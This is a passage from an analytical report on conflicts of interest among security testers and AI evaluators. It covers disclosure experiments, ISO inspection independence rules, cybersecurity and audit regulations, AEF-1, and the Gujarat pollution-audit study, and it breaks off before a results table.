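Disclosing the conflict raised the advice by $4.00, but the gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50. Estimators made clearly larger errors when they knew about the conflict. They also earned less, though that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

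The table also shows that the average estimate was almost exactly right when the conflict was disclosed, even though individual guesses were further off. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pulled the average towards the true value. This was a weakness in the design, because an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the right answer.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, avoided the problem by switching to houses. By Cain's account, 261 people took part, and the estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which actually averaged about $190,000. Advisers knew the tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. They kept the same partner for four rounds and wrote their disclosures by hand when the rules required them.

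Advisers suggested $236,138 on average when their conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Estimators subtracted about $11,000 from the advice when they didn't know about the conflict and about $26,000 when they did. Disclosure therefore led advisers to add about $19,000, while estimators subtracted only about $14,000 more. Estimators' pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a round when the conflict was disclosed.

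A later repeat of the house experiment again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but it found little or no effect on the estimates. In the pooled results of the two experiments, warned estimators were still financially worse off. The finding about advisers is better supported than the finding about estimators.

### Why advisers exaggerate and readers adjust too little

Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they feel the audience has had fair warning. Cain and his co-authors call this moral licensing. In one of their follow-up studies, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. Advisers may also exaggerate deliberately to offset the discounting they expect from the audience. The evidence for this is more mixed. Loewenstein and colleagues report that a smaller group of advisers toned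 their advice down because they expected people who knew of the conflict to discount advice that was too obviously exaggerated.

An engineer who would hesitate to call rude replies "critical" might do so comfortably once the first page discloses that the firm sells filters. If moral licence is the problem, the disclosure should be worded so that it doesn't serve as an excuse. The tester could define "critical" in writing before the test begins and confirm in the disclosure that the ratings follow that definition. None of these experiments tried this, but an engineer who inflated a rating would then be breaking an explicit commitment.

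Readers adjust too little partly because a number stays in the mind even when they know they should ignore it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States. They first showed each student a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low, and warned some students that it came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

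Readers also rarely know how large a correction to make. In the earlier example of a vendor with 100 customers, only 42% of its "serious" reports were right, but a customer who learned that the vendor sold filters could not work out that figure from this fact. A disclosure can help by including the vendor's record, if anyone has checked it, or instructions for the customer to repeat the test.

A second, unbiased opinion gives readers another number on which to base their judgment. When Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tried this, disclosure seemed to work only when the biased advice was clearly biased and labelled as conflicted, the other advice was labelled as unbiased, and both arrived at the same time. A bank could commission two reports for the same day, though it would have to pay for both.

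### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, tested this with 240 people. Half of them, the choosers, picked one of two dice to roll for small prizes. Choosers could see both lists of prizes, and die A's were clearly better; 98% of people in a trial run preferred them. In the groups with a conflict of interest, the adviser got a roll only if the chooser picked die B.

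When advisers recommended die B without disclosing their interest, 53% of choosers followed the advice. When advisers disclosed it, 81% did. These choosers trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable turning it down. Sah and her co-authors think the disclosure came across as a request for a favour. Raising the top prize from $20 to $50 widened the gap, with 36% following the advice without disclosure and 82% with it.

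The prizes were still tiny compared with a £33,000 filter, but a manager who does a salesperson a favour with the bank's money gives up nothing personally.

The pressure depended heavily on how choosers learned of the conflict. In another of the experiments, 84% followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when the information came from the researchers. Privacy also reduced the pressure. Of the choosers who heard a disclosure and decided in front of the adviser, 88% picked die B, but only 50% did once the adviser had left and they could change their minds. A bank could get much of this benefit for free by having its purchasing department collect the tester's statement and by deciding about the filter after the tester has left.

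### When disclosure helped

In all these experiments, the advisers could not avoid their conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let some advisers give theirs up. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in, while their partners saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the number filled in. Partners earned $5 for a guess within ten of the right number. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired as before, and the average exaggeration rose from 29 dots to 92.

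The researchers then let a new set of advisers choose between earning $10 if their partner guessed at least 100 too high and $5 if the partner guessed accurately. The share choosing the conflicted deal fell from 63% when nobody would find out to 33% when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, average exaggeration also fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who guessed accurately rose from 14% to 35%.

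In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% took the conflicted deal if it stayed secret and 16% if they had to disclose it. The figure was nearly as low, 23%, when disclosure was voluntary, but the researchers told partners whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Readers of a security report that has no section on conflicts get no such notice.

Advisers in the second experiment had to give up about half their earnings to avoid the conflict, and most who did so cited an ethical reason. This is encouraging, but they earned only a few dollars, and a line of products is harder for a firm to give up.

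Other researchers have found that disclosure helps when advisers face penalties for bias, or when readers get many rounds of feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such results carry over to real life, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A tester who inflates a rating to "critical" is seldom clearly lying, and may believe the rating. Buyers who deal repeatedly with the same kind of adviser should do better; Cain's examples are institutional investors and experienced lawyers. A large bank that commissions dozens of tests a year might learn how much to discount each vendor's ratings, but a small company buying its first test could not.

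### What AI evaluators disclose

Most published AI evaluations have left out the information that such a buyer would need. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 reports on leading AI models, released between 2023 and early 2025. They proposed that every report should cover who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They then scored each report on how fully it covered these points:

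| What the report covered | Reports, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access to the model, computing power or time | 7 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| When the findings would go out of date | 0 |

The three reports that covered selection, conflicts or contracts all came from AI developers, two from Google and one from Cohere. They mostly described the terms for people who did the same tasks as the AI for comparison, rather than for the evaluators. The reports by outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, the British AI Security Institute and METR (a non-profit that tests what AI models can do), scored zero on these topics.

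The scores measure what evaluators disclosed in their reports, so a zero doesn't mean an evaluator had a conflict. A government institute may have thought its position too obvious to mention. Evaluators also had little reason under the rules to say more. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues checked, eight called for information about selection, pay or conflicts, and two called for information about access.

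Some evaluators have since published their own rules. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard it helped other evaluators to write. It promises to state in every public report whether it received funding, which versions of the model it could test and any other conflicts. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to hide unfavourable findings, and SecureBio says whether any removals affect its conclusions. When an evaluator states that it received no funding, readers can tell that it didn't just leave the disclosure out.

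Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) consists mostly of prohibitions. Apollo asks for a fair market price, refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These rules do more than disclosure to prevent bias in favour of the company, but they don't require each report to state who paid. Apollo published them before it began selling its monitor, Watcher, which gives the whole firm an interest that excluding individual employees can't address. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it ran evaluations for all the major AI labs in 2025, so its reports on any of their models should now mention that it sells Watcher.

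Governments have also begun to give advice. The Canadian AI Safety Institute contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?* to a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies. The paper lists potential conflicts among five things every evaluator should report, but it gives them one short paragraph and leaves them out of its opening list of key points. That paragraph tells evaluators to disclose their relationship with the system's developer or deployer. The bank's tester could do that by declaring its fee, without ever mentioning the filter. The paper also sensibly tells evaluators to keep dangerous attack methods secret, which leaves readers with less to check for themselves and makes them rely more on the evaluator's word.

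Nobody routinely verifies these statements either, a limit that Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, only 2% of the economists thought that academic economists disclosed their conflicts properly. Economists were also more lenient about conflicts in their own field. Compared with finance specialists, specialists in industrial organisation, which includes antitrust, were more forgiving of a conflicted antitrust expert and less forgiving of a conflicted financial consultant. Similar leniency could be a problem in AI, because Staufer and colleagues' interviewees said that other evaluators currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do.

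### A condition for other remedies

Disclosure barely changes the tester's incentive. Recommending the filter is still more profitable, and the tester is more likely to be caught exaggerating only if somebody reads the statement and checks the report. On this evidence, disclosure is a remedy only when it persuades an evaluator to give up the conflict. Otherwise, other people have to apply the remedy, and they need the disclosure to do it. A bank has to know about the filter before it can ask a second firm to review the ratings the filter may have influenced, and a regulator can't enforce a ban on ties unless evaluators have to declare them.

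Loewenstein and colleagues favour disclosure because people deserve accurate information, but they warn against letting it replace efforts to remove conflicts. The bank's tester, for example, could agree before the test not to sell the bank anything for two years afterwards, which would leave it with less to disclose.

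## Rules that separate testing from selling, and how testers are accredited

A tester's promise not to sell a bank anything for two years protects the bank only if someone notices when the tester breaks it. Industries that have long depended on inspection, such as lifts and pressure vessels, handle this with a chain of organisations that check one another. Cybersecurity has several such chains, some much stronger than others. AI testing has rules, but almost nobody checks that testers follow them.

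### A chain of checks

Suppose the bank's chatbot had to pass an official inspection. Someone would first write a standard for it, such as a rule that it must never reveal one customer's data to another. An inspection body would then examine the chatbot and decide whether it meets the standard, which is what ISO (2026) means by inspection.

A different standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers the inspection body's competence, impartiality and consistency. An accreditor checks whether the body meets it. Britain's accreditor is UKAS, Australia's is NATA, and ANAB is one of several in the United States. The accreditor's staff read the body's contracts, personnel files and past reports, and watch its inspectors at work. If satisfied, the accreditor grants accreditation, a formal finding that the body is competent and impartial.

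Accreditors also check each other. Teams from other countries examine whether an accreditor follows ISO/IEC 17011, which forbids it from selling inspections or consultancy. Accreditors that pass recognise one another's decisions. The international association behind these arrangements, formerly ILAC, is now called Global ACI, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

Nobody above the inspection body routinely tests the chatbot again. Suppose the body inspects 500 chatbots a year and gets 25 badly wrong. An accreditor who reads ten reports at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of those 25, and might not spot the mistake from the paperwork. Accreditation is therefore better at catching bad habits, such as using untrained inspectors, than a single bad report.

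The inspection body pays its accreditor, so the accreditor could also be tempted to be lenient. EU law allows each country only one national accreditor and forbids accreditors to compete, which makes it hard for inspection bodies to shop around for a lenient one. American accreditors compete with each other.

### The ties that ISO standards forbid

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out in March 2026, and accredited bodies have three years to move to it. It replaces the old edition's three types of independence (A, B and C) with two, Type A and Type non-A, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*.

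NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) sets out the rules for each type. A Type A body and its staff may not do anything that could conflict with their independent judgement. In particular, they may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the inspected item "or similar competitive items". The body can't belong to a company that does any of these things. It also can't be linked to a separate company that does, whether through common owners, board appointees, shared managers or a contract, unless the link gives no power to influence the result.

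A Type non-A body may both supply and inspect, but it must keep the two responsibilities separate within the organisation and have different people supply and inspect any one item. However, an inspection scheme can explicitly let one person do both if this doesn't compromise the results. The same body can be Type A for some of its work and non-A for the rest. Neither type may pay staff in a way that influences what they find, which should rule out paying a test engineer commission on filter sales.

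The detailed list suits a manufacturer that inspects its own products, where the danger is leniency. It fits the bank's tester less well, because the tester doesn't make chatbots and the filter it hopes to sell is neither the inspected item nor a competitor to it. Only the general ban on conflicting activities clearly covers the first test, and an accreditor would have to decide how to apply that ban. Once the bank installs the filter, the tester supplies part of the system, so the list clearly bars it from doing a Type A inspection the following year.

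OpenAI bought Promptfoo. Because OpenAI makes AI models, these rules mean Promptfoo could not be a Type A inspector of OpenAI's models or its competitors' models. It might qualify as Type non-A if different people built and inspected the models.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to bodies that audit and certify management systems (ISO, 2024), is stricter about advice. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to handle something like information security. Under the 2015 edition, a certifier "shall not offer or provide management system consultancy" to anyone, including companies it has no plans to certify. Other parts of the same legal entity and companies the certifier controls may not offer it either.

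If a client has taken advice from a consultancy with a looser relationship to the certifier, the standard recognises a wait of at least two years as a way to reduce the threat to impartiality. It treats auditors who have personally advised the client in much the same way. Certifiers also may not suggest that using a particular consultancy would make certification easier, faster or cheaper.

An auditor who finds a fault must not propose a solution. This makes it hard to use an audit to sell other services, but it can duplicate work. An auditor may know exactly how a company should repair its customer database and still have to leave another firm to work it out. Under the same rule, Darby and Karni's mechanic, who has already taken the transmission apart, would have to put it back together and send the driver elsewhere for the repair.

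### What cybersecurity schemes forbid

Few cybersecurity schemes go that far. Qualified security assessors (QSAs) check how shops and payment companies protect card data. FedRAMP assessors examine cloud services that US government agencies want to use, and CMMC assessors examine American defence contractors. CREST is a membership body for penetration-testing firms and similar companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires larger financial companies to commission realistic attacks on their live systems, normally every three years.

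The table compares these with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and with Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for yearly audits.

| Scheme | Bar on advising or selling | Who enforces it | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards (PCI QSA) | An assessor may not assess a company it controls or has invested in. It may recommend its own products if it also recommends alternatives | PCI Security Standards Council | Loss of QSA status |
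| US government cloud (FedRAMP) | A firm may not assess a cloud service that it helped to prepare | FedRAMP and the accreditor | Loss of recognition |
| US defence contractors (CMMC) | Nobody may help assess a company they prepared for a CMMC assessment within the past three years | The Cyber AB, under the defence department | Loss of accreditation |
| CREST membership | No general bar; members follow a code of conduct | CREST | Loss of membership |
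| EU finance (DORA) | No general bar. A company's in-house testers must be free of conflicts, and outsiders must run every third test | Financial supervisors | Penalties on the financial company under national law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | An auditor may not sell an audited company bookkeeping, internal audit, the design of financial computer systems or several other services | SEC and the accounting oversight board | Fines and loss of the right to audit listed companies |
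| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An auditor may not sell the platform related services for 12 months before the audit or 12 months after it | European Commission | Fine on the platform of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The payment card rules come closest to relying on disclosure alone. An assessor must say in its report if the client uses security products that the assessor makes or manages, but it is then allowed to recommend more of them. This probably gives a shopkeeper limited protection, since disclosure helped people so little in the experiments.

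The defence scheme has the most complete chain of accreditation in the table. Its assessors must meet ISO/IEC 17020, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), and the body that accredits them must satisfy the international rules for accreditors. But the scheme's three-year bar applies to past consulting. It addresses leniency by stopping consultants from assessing their own work, but does less about an assessor who hopes to win the repair contract afterwards.

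Only a bar on later sales removes the reward for overstating a problem, and Article 37 includes one. An auditor must not have provided "non-audit services related to the matters audited" in the year before the audit, and must promise not to provide them in the year after. Such a promise would prevent the bank's tester from earning the £20,000 of extra margin for 12 months. A patient vendor might still find an alarming report worthwhile if half its customers would wait that year and then buy. The same article prohibits fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years.

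Both EU laws penalize the company under test. A platform that hires an auditor with a forbidden tie must answer to the Commission, and a bank that uses an unfit tester must answer to its supervisor. This gives buyers a reason to ask about conflicts. An unsuitable tester loses a client but may still be allowed to test other companies.

Under DORA, external testers need good technical references and insurance, and they must hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct. These requirements don't prevent them from selling the remedy. If the bank were subject to DORA, its tester could still lawfully rate a problem "critical" and quote a price for the filter in the same report.

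### How well the accountants' ban has worked

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged the accounts. The Act therefore bars auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit, and requires the audit committee of the client's board to approve most others, such as tax advice.

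The SEC has enforced the ban. In 2019 it charged PwC over 19 projects for 15 audit clients. In one project, PwC had helped to design and install software connected with a client's financial reporting, so its auditors might have had to rely on a system that their own colleagues had helped to build. PwC paid more than $7.9 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows that a very large firm with a compliance department can break a clear rule repeatedly. A client who likes the software has no reason to complain, so someone with legal powers has to look for violations.

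It is less certain that the ban made audits more accurate. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied companies in financial distress and found no significant link between how much an auditor earned from other services and how readily it warned that a company might fail. Fear of lawsuits and of damage to their reputation may have kept those auditors honest. Security testers have less to fear from either, so the finding may not apply to them. The audit fee was also nearly half of what Enron paid its auditor, so it is unclear how much a ban alone could have done.

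### Ways around the rules

The simplest way around a ban on selling advice is to let a sister company sell it. Suppose an investment fund owns both a certifier and a consultancy. The fund doesn't have to tell auditors what to do, because the certifier's managers know that the consultancy's clients expect to pass and that the fund profits when they do. ISO/IEC 17020 covers common ownership but exempts owners who have "no ability to influence the outcome of an inspection". An accreditor can check for shared managers and suspicious contracts, but it has more trouble checking what a manager thinks the owner wants.

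Referrals can create the same pressure without any shared ownership. A software company that helps start-ups prepare for security audits might send 50 of them a year to the same auditor, which charges £8,000 per audit. If the auditor fails one, the software company may start recommending somebody else, so the auditor risks losing £400,000 a year instead of £8,000. A rule that only forbids referral fees would not prevent this, because the pressure exists even if the auditor pays no commission.

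The accusations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, concern an arrangement of this kind. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence for its customers and drafted auditors' conclusions, which cooperative audit firms then approved with little checking. Delve denied this, saying that it provided software, independent auditors issued the final reports, and customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network.

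An anonymous accusation and Delve's denial don't establish that anyone faked a report. But Delve's own account confirms that it both prepared customers for the audit and introduced many of them to the auditor. That is legal, and plenty of honest firms do it. Still, clients who rely on a customer's audit report would want to know how many of the auditor's other customers came through Delve, and how many of those failed.

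Staff can create conflicts of interest when they change jobs. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. ISO/IEC 17020 has a looser rule that requires inspection bodies to keep watching for threats to impartiality, including their staff's relationships. Neither rule can do much about auditors or inspectors who hope to be hired by the companies they examine.

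Assessors may also compete on how easy they are to satisfy. At £150 an hour, an assessor who spends 60 hours on a client has to charge £9,000, while one who spends 20 hours can charge £3,000 and finish sooner. A client who only needs a certificate to close a sale will be tempted by the second, even if neither assessor has any forbidden ties. ISO/IEC 27006-1, which applies the certification rules to information security, limits this by linking the length of an audit to the size of the organisation, but it doesn't ensure that the auditor uses the time well.

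The suit against Trustwave, which sold both payment card assessments and security services, shows how little a dispute can reveal about conflicts of interest. In late 2013 hackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, which said it had passed its payment card assessment that September. In March 2014 two banks, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued Target and Trustwave. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's network, reported no vulnerabilities and then failed to notice the theft while monitoring the network.

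Trustwave's chief executive replied that his company did not monitor Target's network. Both banks dropped the case within about a week. No court decided whether Trustwave had done the work badly or whether its other business had affected its judgement. A breach soon after a clean assessment justifies investigating the assessor but doesn't prove leniency, because a system that meets the standard in September can change by November. In 2016 the FTC ordered nine card-data assessors to explain how they worked and what else they sold to clients, which was a better way to look for a pattern than a lawsuit about one theft.

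### Certifying how an AI company is run

The most complete accreditation chain in AI mostly checks how companies manage AI rather than the models themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, including how a company assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them. Bodies that certify companies against it must meet the extra requirements in ISO/IEC 42006:2025 and follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, including its ban on consultancy. National accreditors enforce both standards for certifiers and can withdraw a certifier's accreditation.

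A certificate of this kind is evidence that a developer has a working procedure for tasks such as testing a model before release. It doesn't show whether the model passed or whether the tests were any good, so a bank could buy a chatbot from a certified company and still find two leaks in it.

No comparable chain exists for the people who test AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), reports that there are not yet any criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. (An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a body licensed or designated to check AI systems against set criteria.) One reason is that an accreditor normally needs an accepted method to check testers against, such as those for measuring the pressure in a boiler, and AI evaluators still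 disagree about how to count a successful attack on a chatbot.

### What AEF-1 asks of AI evaluators

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is the nearest thing to an independence standard for testing AI models. The Forum is an association of twelve research organisations, including METR and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the Forum an industry group. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the Forum and is AEF-1's first author.

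AEF-1 prohibits payment that depends on the results. Evaluators must be free to choose their own methods. They must disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate, and report what access they had and any limits on what they could publish. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

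SecureBio, a member of the Forum, describes in more detail how it follows AEF-1. It does not let AI developers have organisational or financial control over its work. If it thinks its access to a model was too limited for a proper assessment, it says so in its public report. It usually publishes that report separately so that a developer can't take the findings out of context. These commitments are useful, but the public mostly has to take SecureBio's word that it keeps them, because AEF-1 has no accreditor and no penalty for breaking it.

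The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that evaluators could comply with AEF-1 and still be captured by the industry. He imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones.

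If Kalkar and colleagues describe the rule correctly, and a sister counts as immediate family, the sister's shares should already exclude her brother from the evaluation. But one of his employees could take it over and still know which findings he would prefer. The job offer is a better objection because, according to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment overlooks pending offers, recent jobs and past consulting. He adds that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

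Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. ISO/IEC 17020 is much stricter, since a Type A body can have no such tie to a maker of competing items. A rival AI company that controlled an evaluator would gain from harsh results, so the evaluator might overstate its findings, whereas the job offer encourages leniency.

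*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), traced connections among the Forum's members. METR's former chief operating officer, who still sits on its board, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many members have also grown with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI. These ties make it awkward for the Forum's members to be the only judges of each other's independence, though they don't show that any evaluation was wrong.

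The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more than disclosure, at least for embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September 2026, calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, and that have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies. The commercial condition would affect Apollo Research if an AI developer it evaluated became a major customer for its monitor. However, the word "significant" is open to interpretation, and the letter is not binding.

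Six large companies made an even vaguer promise the same month. According to NPR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document at a meeting with President Trump that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No uniform rules determine who qualifies. Kalkar and colleagues note that Anthropic has worked with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. A ban on advising the companies it evaluates would matter far more to Accenture, a very large consultancy, than to a small non-profit.

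### Shares, recent employees and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes letting shareholders help with an audit but not lead it. Some cases fit this rule awkwardly. An auditor's pension may hold an index fund that includes several AI companies, which almost nobody would call corrupting. A former employee may hold shares in a private company and be unable to sell them at short notice. The paper calls for more specific rules for such cases and suggests adapting those that accountants already use.

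Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question while someone else led the audit. They acknowledge that a respected lead auditor could be appointed in name only while the subcontractor did all the work. To discourage this, they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that improved results in financial auditing.

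Another proposal is that audit firms should avoid depending on any one client, because dependence gives them a reason to be lenient. In accounting, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven leading AI developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could earn money from other work. But if that work is selling safeguards or advice, the firm has a reason to exaggerate the risks it finds.

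To enforce these rules, the paper calls on governments to set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. This body would write standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which ordinary accreditors seldom do. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of its board seats. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would sell or perform such audits, so they have an interest in the demand for them, though their organisations would also be inspected.

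Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for an evaluation company, favour a similar overseer that performs no evaluations of its own. IVOs could not sell remedies or advice to the companies they evaluate. The overseer would approve each IVO only for particular kinds of work, so one qualified to assess AI tutors in schools couldn't automatically assess hacking abilities. It would review some evaluations at random and others because they were important or had attracted credible complaints. An IVO whose evidence didn't support its conclusion would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. Other proposals, including the one in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would create a single body to both accredit and fund evaluators.

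The most useful of these ideas may be one that Kalkar and colleagues borrow from forensic science, where laboratories test their staff on samples with known answers. An accredited certification body, separate from the overseer, would test AI evaluators in the same way, mixing the tests into ordinary work where possible so that evaluators couldn't recognize them. Economists tested repair shops similarly by planting a faulty memory module. The certification body could give evaluators from ten firms a chatbot with two known leaks and a tendency to be rude, then compare what they found and how severe they said it was. This could reveal problems that checking for forbidden ties can't. Firms that missed the leaks would look careless or lenient, and firms that called the rudeness "critical" would seem to be exaggerating, especially if they sold a filter for it.

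### When there are too few experts to exclude

Every rule that disqualifies testers shrinks an already small field. Suppose 300 people in the world can test the most capable AI systems well. If 100 of them own shares in a leading developer or recently worked for one, and another 50 work for firms that sell safeguards or advice, a strict rule excludes half. With teams of ten taking three months over each audit, the field could carry out 60 audits a year instead of 120. That might be enough overall but still leave one specialism with far too few testers. If only a dozen people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, losing half of them may leave no complete team.

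In AI, a waiting period can make much of the knowledge that qualifies an engineer as an evaluator out of date. An engineer who left an AI company two years ago may know little about the models it now sells, whereas an accountant who left a bank two years ago still knows how bank accounts work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that waiting periods limit people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. Regularly replacing evaluators has a similar drawback, because each new team has to learn the developer's systems. The paper concludes that excluding everyone with a past connection to a leading developer would be impractical and undesirable, and it relies more on disclosure and case-by-case management.

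That is reasonable for past jobs, since a strict rule would have such large drawbacks. But managing conflicts case by case gives a lot of discretion to whoever manages them, which at present is usually the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and AI company staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. A field that excuses most of its conflicts because it is small may also find it harder to attract outsiders without them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. This would take time, and some academics will have their own ties to AI companies.

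A ban on selling remedies to a company under test is easier to justify in a small field because it restricts what firms can sell without excluding any testers. The engineer who found the bank's two leaks could keep testing, but the engineer's employer would have to choose, for each customer, whether to test or to sell. Some firms would choose to sell, since products bring in more money and supply the attack data that makes their testers good. If too many did, the field would lose testers, so the ban preserves the supply of testers only where somebody will pay enough for testing alone.

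## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A firm that sells tests but no remedies still wants its customers to come back. Suppose it tests the systems of the 100 customers from the earlier example, 30 with a serious flaw and 70 with a minor one. The firm has noticed that customers who get bad news often try another firm the next year, so it passes all 70 systems with minor flaws and half of the 30 with serious ones.

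All 15 of the firm's alarms are correct, but 15 of its 85 clean reports, or 18%, are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 30% before the test to 18%, which is probably less than the customer assumes. By contrast, the vendor that sold filters gave reliable clean reports, but most of its alarms were false.

On the earlier figures, a customer with a serious flaw loses a net £25,000 by going without the filter. The 15 missed flaws therefore cost customers £375,000, while the vendor's 42 false alarms could cost them £1.05 million. Leniency looks like the cheaper bias if only customers' losses are counted, but it costs more if each missed flaw also does more than £45,000 of harm to other people, such as account holders whose records leak.

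The incentive to be lenient has much the same form as the incentive to exaggerate. Let *r* be the amount by which a harsh report lowers the chance that the client hires the evaluator again, and *V* the profit the evaluator expects from that client's future business. As before, *q* is the chance that someone exposes the bias and *L* is what the evaluator then loses. Leniency pays when

*r* × *V* > *q* × *L*

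If a harsh report lowers the chance of further work by 30 percentage points (*r*), and that work would bring £40,000 in profit (*V*), leniency is worth £12,000 to the evaluator. If leniency also carries a 5% chance of losing £200,000, its expected cost is £10,000, so the evaluator still gains by being lenient. *V* includes everything the client might buy, so banning the evaluator from selling remedies reduces it but leaves the fees for future testing. If somebody other than the client chooses the evaluator, *r* falls close to zero.

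### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that this works comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years testing a different way of running these audits, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

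The original scheme had several rules that AI testing still lacks. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

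In 2009 the researchers and the regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233 joined a reformed scheme with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
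3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The payment in the last step depends on accuracy, so it doesn't reward an auditor for finding many violations or few.

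Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that hired their own auditors. The results for all pollutants were roughly as follows:

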